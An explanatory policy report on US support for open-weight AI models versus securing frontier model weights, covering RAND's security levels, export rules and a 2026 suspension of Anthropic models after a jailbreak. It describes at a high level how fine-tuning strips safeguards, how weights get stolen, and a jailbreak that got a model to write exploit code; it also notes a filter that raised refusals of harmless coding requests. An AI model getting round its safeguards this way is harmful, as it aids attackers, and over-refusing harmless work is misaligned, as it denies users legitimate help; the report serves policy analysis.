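# Promoting American open-weight AI models while securing frontier model weights

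## Open weights, closed weights and weight security

An AI language model consists mostly of one very large file of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs it on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. After training, the weights determine how the model turns a question into an answer.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Its weights fill terabytes of storage and are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anyone who obtains the weights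 therefore gets the result of the training investment without paying for it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets others use the model through an app or an online interface. Users cannot copy the model or run it on their own machines, and they can adapt it only in the ways the developer offers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", which overstates how much the developer has shared. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights but hold back the training data or the full code, so nobody outside can rebuild the model from scratch.

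### What a holder of weights can do

Someone who has a model's weights can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. This takes far less skill and computing power than the original training. A team might fine-tune a model on a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes how hostile users can remove a model's safeguards this way and then distribute the altered version freely. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect this. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive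 fine-tuning, though NTIA judged in 2024 that too little was known about how well the different kinds work.

A holder of the weights can also run the model privately, which matters to a hospital or a bank that does not want its records on another company's servers. In *AI security policy*, a working draft on cybersecurity, ekr (2026) observes that anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust the provider with the data they send. Local models are somewhat safer in this respect, unless whoever trained them built in something malicious.

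Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see what people do with the model, block a user or withdraw the file. Distribution sites can take a model down, but people who already have it can still share it. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host to shut down. License terms give the developer little control over use. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose license prohibited military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used.

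Closed models can also be misused. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. But the developer of a closed model can screen requests, fix the weakness and block the user's account. NTIA found that these remedies do not work reliably once the weights are public.

### Publication and theft

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model unobserved, strip its safeguards and pass the file on, whether the developer published the weights or a thief took them. A stolen copy is also as hard to get back as a published one. RAND lists only two other things a thief needs: computing power and the model's architecture (the design of the network), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

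Publishing weights differs from having them stolen, first, in who ends up with the model. Publication is lawful and gives the model to everyone at once, including people who could never have broken into an AI company. Theft gives it to one thief, who is probably a state or a well-funded criminal group if the developer's defenses are any good, and who has reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never learns of the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they know about. A developer and its government could therefore keep planning around a lead they had already lost. Publication avoids this danger because everyone knows the model is available, and defenders can study the same model that attackers use.

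Published and stolen models usually differ as well. A developer chooses which model to publish, and NTIA notes that this is not always its most advanced, whereas a thief will target the best one.

Leaks fall in between. A thief or a careless partner can put a developer's weights on the internet, which is the same as publication except that the developer never agreed to it. RAND counts one such leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press accounts of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

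Whether it is worse for a model's weights to be published or stolen depends on the harm in question. In August 2025 *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. If that is the worry, publishing such a model would do more damage than a foreign intelligence service stealing it and keeping it secret, because the theft would help the service little and extremists not at all. If the worry is a rival state catching up, the secret theft of the best model is the greater danger, and publishing an older one may hardly matter. Publication also has benefits that theft does not, including safety research by people outside the big companies and better tools for defenders.

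RAND argues in its security study that securing individual copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access at all.

### RAND's five security levels

Weight security means the measures that stop outsiders and insiders from stealing a model's weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, including tricking an employee into revealing a password, bribery, tampering with equipment and armed break-ins. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

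| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defense |
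| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND describes the higher security levels more cautiously, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND's experts largely agreed on the lower levels but split over the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that getting there would probably take help from the national security agencies.

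*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of security requirements written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes a network with no outside connections, containing "weight enclaves" that data can leave only slowly, so that a thief who defeated every other defense still could not steal terabytes of data. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 developers will be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

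### What the leading developers have reached

Public evidence for 2026, much of it outside estimates, points to security of roughly SL3 at best. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the frontier companies as a group at broadly SL3, which would not stop a determined state. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorized users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A weight thief would also try to use a contractor's access, although using a model without permission is different from taking its weights.

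Anthropic has published the most detailed account. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that it protects its stronger models against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. Its controls include caps on how much data can leave sensitive systems and a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques from this claim, because stopping them would take security "beyond what we've currently achieved". The company gives no RAND level, but its claim falls somewhat short of RAND's SL3, because insiders are central to that level. In May 2025, the month it first applied this standard to a model, Anthropic widened the insider exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders.

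Critics doubt even the narrower claim. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the commitments include protection against corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all serve Anthropic's models from their own clouds. Anthropic has since updated its account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the newer document, identifies offensive hacking ability as the main reason for the changes in it, including those to the appendix on weight security.

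Less information is available about the others. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* reports that Google DeepMind recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, with SL4 reserved for models that could do AI research almost without people. The article judges OpenAI's stated measures to be about SL2 or slightly better, and finds that Google DeepMind's plans lack the detail that would make them credible. These judgments are based on published plans, so actual practice could be better or worse.

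SL4 remains a recommendation from developers. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes with approval that Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4, but the policy does so in advice to the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarizes the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a company that made them alone might fall behind.

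### Distillation, lag, marginal risk and capability thresholds

Securing a model's weights does not fully protect its capabilities. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, copies capability without access to the weights. A developer that sells access to its model is exposed to distillation however well it guards the weights, which is why Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets to protect. Know-how is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) notes that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on.

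NTIA expected open-weight models to show abilities similar to those of the leading closed models within months or years. The shorter this lag, the less time a developer gains by keeping its own weights secure.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what is already available by other means. NTIA compares an open model with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with the open models that people have already downloaded. It warns against using marginal risk to justify an unsafe release on the grounds that equally unsafe models are already out.

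A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs extra protection or must not be openly released. For example, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, describes how the company moved a model to stronger security because it could no longer show that the model was far enough below a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers in 2025 with published policies for keeping such risks at an acceptable level (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*).

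### The question

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called both for leading American open-weight models and for helping AI companies protect their innovations from theft. These policies seem to conflict if the government guards weights on a nonproliferation rationale, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of as many hands as possible, whoever built the model. Publication gives the weights to far more people than theft would. The policies can still fit together if the published models are weak enough to add little marginal risk and the guarded ones are not. They can also fit if the government guards weights for a different reason. Under a lead rationale, it wants to keep the United States ahead of China in capability, so it has reason to stop the theft of the best models but can allow the release of lesser ones. Under a market-share rationale, it wants most of the world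 to run on American models and chips, so it has reason to want American open models everywhere. Which of these reasons drives US policy?

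## What the 2025 documents say about open models and lab security

Both policies are older than the AI Action Plan. The Biden administration had already decided not to restrict open-weight models and had begun to help AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies.

The decision on open models came in NTIA's July 2024 report. The chapter on the government's options is titled online *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, after an option the agency did not choose. Under that option, the government could ban the publication of some models' weights, put export controls on them, or require a staged release, in which the developer widens access as it learns about the risks. NTIA also considered promoting open models through subsidies or government purchasing. It recommended a middle course of collecting evidence about open and closed models, building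 up the staff and skills to respond to a dangerous one, and leaving publication unrestricted in the meantime.

The case for restricting open weights was that it could keep models trained on biological data away from would-be weapon makers and stop rival countries from building on American work. But NTIA pointed out that the risks would remain if other capable countries kept publishing weights, and that talent and investment might move to those countries. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source code. NTIA was also wary of promoting open weights, which the White House chose to do a year later. NTIA warned that encouraging openness might make many of the risks worse, because a model that created new biological or cyber threats would be available to everyone "from foreign nations to amateur technologists".

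President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI addressed theft by making foreign spying on American AI companies a high priority for the intelligence agencies and telling the government to give developers the information they need to protect themselves. It also made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the industry's main contact for voluntary tests. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

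### The AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued the rule. Most of it dealt with AI chips, which companies would need a license to send abroad, but it also added an export control on the weights of advanced closed models.

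The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a number the bureau used as a rough measure of capability. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at about double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule covered no existing model. A developer would need a license to send a covered model's weights to any other country. The bureau would presume denial if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allied countries and territories, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from this group could move weights abroad without a license if they met certain security conditions.

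Published weights were exempt, and they also determined how far the control on closed weights reached. The rule's text, which an online archive of AI policy documents reproduces in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), excludes any closed model whose training took fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore the larger of two numbers:

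threshold = max(10^26, operations needed to match the best published model)

If a company published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the control would begin at that level, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a license. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the same effect. The exclusion applied no matter who published the model, so a Chinese release would have loosened American controls as much as an American one.

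This moving part of the threshold probably had no effect yet in January 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models at the time, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two-fifths of the fixed threshold.

The moving threshold makes sense in terms of marginal risk, since requiring a license for weights no better than those anyone can download for free protects nothing. But it also meant that the rule protected closed models' lead over open ones, not any particular capability. If open models had become good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the rule would no longer have covered equally capable closed models.

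The bureau gave reasons of both kinds for the rule. It cited the US intelligence agencies' assessment that AI could help with military uses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also quoted the 2018 export control law, under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology. The worry about non-experts is a nonproliferation rationale, and it applies more strongly to a published model than to a closed one. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the bureau justified the exemption by finding that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". It could therefore have changed its mind as models improved.

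The essay describes a paradox here, because the government cannot stop advanced AI from spreading once developers publish weights. That is true of published models, but the control on closed models could still have been useful because they would have been well ahead of anything anyone could download, at least at first. The rule's value depended on how long that lead would last.

The rule also set security requirements for anyone who stored controlled weights abroad under the license exemption. These operators had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organization's data, screen staff, and run a program to detect insider threats. Outside assessors had to certify the data center's security every year. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If a thief could extract the whole model through a connection in six months or less, the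 operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A two-terabyte model would take six months to extract at about 130 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

These duties also applied to data centers that wanted the bureau's special approval to receive large numbers of chips. A lab that kept its weights on servers in the United States and did not seek this approval had no such duties. Under an exemption at the end of the security guidelines, nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so an operator could lawfully post online a model it had been protecting against theft.

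The Biden administration, which worried publicly about AI-assisted weapons, had already combined strict protection for closed weights with complete freedom to publish. It did so because it judged that the open models of the time were not dangerous enough to restrict. This weakens any argument that the combination must come from a wish for market share.

None of these requirements was ever enforced. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions. In May, two months before the White House published its own plan, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice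 of withdrawal and a replacement. The bureau's Federal Register entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links to a planned regulation titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

### The AI Action Plan

The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan consists mainly of recommended actions for federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which reproduces the text, classifies it as applying primarily to the government and not to companies. Five passages in the plan concern open models and security.

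| Passage | Who acts | What they are to do | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI | The White House science office, the Commerce Department (through its standards agency NIST, and NTIA) and the National Science Foundation | Make computing power easier to rent, give researchers more access to it, and encourage smaller businesses to use open models | Nothing |
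| Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations | The Defense and Homeland Security departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies | Work with leading developers so that companies can protect themselves from hackers and insiders | Nothing |
| Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage | The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council, NIST and CAISI | Write security standards for these data centers and move agencies onto classified computing systems | Nothing, unless they want to run models there |
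| Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models | CAISI, with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks | Test American models together with their developers, and test foreign models for hidden dangers | Nothing |
| Export American AI to Allies and Partners | The Commerce and State departments and the federal trade and export-finance agencies | Collect proposals from industry groups for complete AI packages and help to close the deals | Nothing, unless they want federal help, when the deals must meet American security requirements |

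**Open models.** The White House gives practical reasons for supporting open models. Startups can build on them without depending on one supplier, and organizations with sensitive data can run them on their own machines. Academics often need a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments. The plan also says that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". The White House wants these to be American models "founded on American values", and elsewhere in the plan it tells CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

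This is close to a market-share rationale, since it depends on people around the world using American models. The recommended actions are modest by comparison, and most would help users in the United States. The government would develop a market where startups and academics can buy computing power in smaller amounts, as traders do with commodities, without long contracts with the big cloud companies. It would also expand a program that gives researchers access to private companies' computers and models, and write a new national research plan. The only action that mentions open models is the last, which tells NTIA to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them. None of the actions would pay a company to train an open model at the frontier, and none would promote open models abroad.

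The White House also wrote that the decision to release a model openly or keep it closed is "fundamentally up to the developer". This means the government will neither ban open release nor press companies to choose it. The goal of having leading American open models therefore depends on companies that may have good commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

The passage on protecting AI innovations consists of two sentences and one recommended action. It opens with the reason for acting, "maintaining American leadership in AI", and does not mention terrorists, weapons or the danger of too many people having a capability. Read on its own, it suggests that the government protects AI companies so that the United States stays ahead.

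The passage also lists American AI companies, their talent, their intellectual property and their systems, so it covers stolen research ideas as well as stolen weights. This fits the lead rationale, because a rival gains more in the long run by learning how to train a better model than by stealing a single copy.

The White House acknowledges here that spreading AI can conflict with guarding it. It wants the government and companies to "appropriately balance" the spread of the newest AI against national security, but it does not explain how, or which models are too sensitive to share. Agencies are to "collaborate" with developers, who can ignore their advice if they find it too expensive. Two related actions are also voluntary. The Department of Homeland Security would give companies guidance on weaknesses in AI systems and set up a center where operators of critical infrastructure share information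 about AI threats.

The strongest language on security concerns the government's own work. The White House wants data centers that handle military and intelligence data to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly the attackers that RAND's SL5 is meant to stop.

The plan's stated reason for this protection is that the models will process sensitive data. The same weights may also sit on the developer's commercial servers, where the standards would not apply, and a foreign intelligence service could try to steal that copy instead. The standards could still help if developers adopted them for their other servers after building one such data center, but the plan does not require this.

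The White House expresses concern about dangerous capabilities most clearly in the passage on evaluation, where it warns that the most powerful models may soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI is to test for these risks with developers. It is also to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, measure how widely people use them and assess the state of the international competition.

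The plan justifies the tests by saying that the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. So the tests are partly a way to forecast what other countries will be able to do. The White House seems to assume that dangerous capabilities will spread, and wants time to prepare. In 2024, NTIA recommended monitoring so that the government could respond to a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The plan keeps the monitoring but does not say what should happen if CAISI finds that a model is dangerous, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights.

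The White House wants to export the full AI technology stack (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan warns that these countries will turn to rivals if the United States fails to meet their demand. The market-share rationale is strongest here, but the list of exports does not distinguish open models from closed ones, so an American company could meet the aim by selling access to a closed model.

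The same part of the plan calls for preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Open-weight models seem to conflict with this, because a Chinese company can download an American model for free and build on it. The White House proposes restrictions on computing hardware instead. It wants to check the location of advanced chips to make sure they are not in countries of concern, increase monitoring abroad, and add export controls on parts for chipmaking machines. This makes some sense, because a downloaded model is of limited use without the computing power to run it, and improving it takes more. But someone who wants to misuse a model on a small scale may need very little computing power, so chip controls do much more to slow a rival state than to stop a terrorist group.

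### What the plan leaves out

The Action Plan sets no capability threshold above which the government would discourage an open release. The Diffusion Rule had no such threshold either, since it exempted published weights however capable the model. But the bureau based this exemption on a comparison of risks and benefits, and could have revisited it. The Action Plan endorses open models without making that depend on such a comparison.

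The White House plan tries to stop biological weapons at the point where someone buys the materials. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar materials only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it would enforce this rather than rely on the suppliers' own assurances. This is one of the few compulsory measures in the plan that address misuse. It would work whether someone used an open or a closed model, because they would need to obtain the materials either way. It would do nothing about cyberattacks, which need no laboratory supplies. It also applies only to institutions with federal funding, so a private buyer could avoid it unless the suppliers screened everyone.

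The plan also places no security requirement on private labs, which is harder to explain if the main aim is to stay ahead of China. If the government feared the theft of frontier weights above all else, it would presumably set a minimum security standard for the companies that hold them, as the Diffusion Rule did for weights stored abroad.

The administration's dislike of regulation probably explains both gaps better than any theory about China. The plan's first section is about removing rules. It praises the repeal of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a step away from an "onerous regulatory regime", and it would limit some federal funding to states with overly burdensome AI regulations, although it accepts that states may pass "prudent laws". A White House with this outlook would be reluctant to impose security standards or release conditions whatever its strategic aim, so their absence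 is weak evidence about motive. The White House's stated reasons are better evidence, and they point more to leadership and influence than to keeping capabilities out of as many hands as possible.

### Congress and the first reactions

In June 2025, a month before the plan appeared, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. The bill would direct the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, to write a playbook for defending advanced AI against theft by foreign adversaries.

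The bill was more specific than the Action Plan about who the thieves are and who should write the security advice. Its playbook would have given companies a common standard without requiring them to meet it. The bill dealt with stolen models, not published ones. Its sponsors were concerned about China, which again suggests that they wanted to protect the American lead in AI.

Early coverage of the Action Plan paid most attention to its support for open models. FedScoop (2025), a federal technology news site, called the plan a strong endorsement of them and highlighted its claim that they have geostrategic value. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, which reviewed the plan for recommendations that might affect open-source developers and did not favor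 either side in the race with China.

Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) came closest to addressing the conflict between the two policies. It described the support for open models as unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. These officials feared that open models would erode the American lead by helping China catch up, while the plan's case for them was that the rest of the world could come to build on American models.

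## Testing closed models and exempting open ones

In April 2026, nine months after the Action Plan, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and let only a small group of partners use the model. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, a republished Bloomberg report, reports that the administration sped up its work on AI safety after the warning.

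### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. It gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release.

The tests determine which models the order covers. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The Action Plan had no such capability threshold. The order's threshold applies only to hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order unless it was also good at cyberattacks. The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, or between American and foreign developers,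 so by its text an open-weight model with strong enough cyber abilities would also be covered.

A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to better protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

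No developer has to take part. The order rules out using its framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also gives the government no new way to stop a release if the tests go badly. But it left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

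Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software against attack.

On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access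 After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The dispute was about a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found in Fable 5. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

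Anthropic later published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Moonshot had released a coding model, Kimi K2.7-Code, under a permissive license. If Anthropic's results are right, the jailbreak added very little risk, because the same help was available elsewhere, including from a Chinese developer that American export controls could hardly reach.

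However, in these tests a company was checking a complaint about its own product. The government may also have worried less about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report than about what a better jailbreak would reveal. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Transformer acknowledges that no one had shown that the open models matched Mythos 5.

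The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country.

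The letter also treated access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The Commerce Department could answer that remote access is enough for a foreign lab to distill a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

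The same law would be much harder to use against an open-weight model. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly claim this exemption even for its closed models, and the claim would be stronger for a model that anyone can download. A letter to the developer would also come too late once the weights were released.

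On June 26 Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to selected American organizations again, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also caused more refusals of harmless coding requests.

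Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Much of this resembles what the June order had invited companies to offer.

The White House also asked OpenAI, without a formal order, to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI complied but objected to this becoming the normal way to release a model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had no problem with extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

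In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that his bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported. The voluntary framework therefore came with an implied threat for developers of strong closed models.

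### The framework of August 2026

On August 4, White House officials presented the finished framework to AI companies at a private meeting. Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies invited, according to *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House did not release the text and had no plans to. The publicly known details come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

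Ramkumar (2026) gives the fullest account in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, published by the Wall Street Journal. His sources said the framework asks for testing only of closed American models that show state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity abilities on benchmarks, and exempts American open-weight models. They expected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to have to work with the government, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. They also said companies and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report a similar description from three people who spoke to Politico in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

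Several news organizations reported the exemption, citing unnamed sources, but no published document confirms it. If the reports are accurate, the framework is narrower than the order behind it. The order uses only a model's cyber abilities to determine whether it counts as a covered frontier model, while the framework also considers where the model comes from and how its developer releases it.

**Chinese open models.** In a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit, sources said the White House told companies that Chinese open-weight models, like American ones, would not be subject to testing. Some reports mention an exemption only for American open models, but both accounts can be true. If the framework asks only the makers of closed American models to submit them, Chinese models are outside it even without an exemption.

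A Chinese company probably would not give an unreleased model to American intelligence officials anyway. The government can still download and test a Chinese model after publication, as the Action Plan told CAISI to do, but by then everyone else can download it too. The exemption did not mean that officials trusted the Chinese developers. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and distilling American models.

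Open-weight models that are exempt at first might face review later if their abilities improve sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua that relays American press reports. The article does not explain how large an improvement would count, who would decide, or whether the review would come before the developer published the stronger model.

### Reasons for the exemption and objections to it

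The White House has not published its reasons, but press reports and officials' remarks suggest three. The simplest is that open models are weaker. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet offer the same advanced capabilities as the top American models. If the government tests the strongest closed models first, it may learn what open models will be able to do some months later, and the trusted partners can use that time to fix weaknesses in their systems.

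This is a good reason to start with closed models, but it does not explain why the framework needs to exempt open ones. A weak open model would fall below the cyber threshold anyway. The exemption changes the outcome only for open models strong enough to meet the threshold, and those are the ones where testing would be most useful. The exemption might still spare developers some uncertainty, since the benchmarks are classified and a company would otherwise have to ask the government whether its model met the threshold.

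The exemption may also be meant to spare developers, especially small ones, a month's delay and extra security requirements that could be expensive. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that regulation would "strangle growth, development and innovation", and that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. But the cyber threshold already protects most small developers, because few of them could train a model that reaches it. Nvidia and Meta, which also make American open models, can easily afford the tests.

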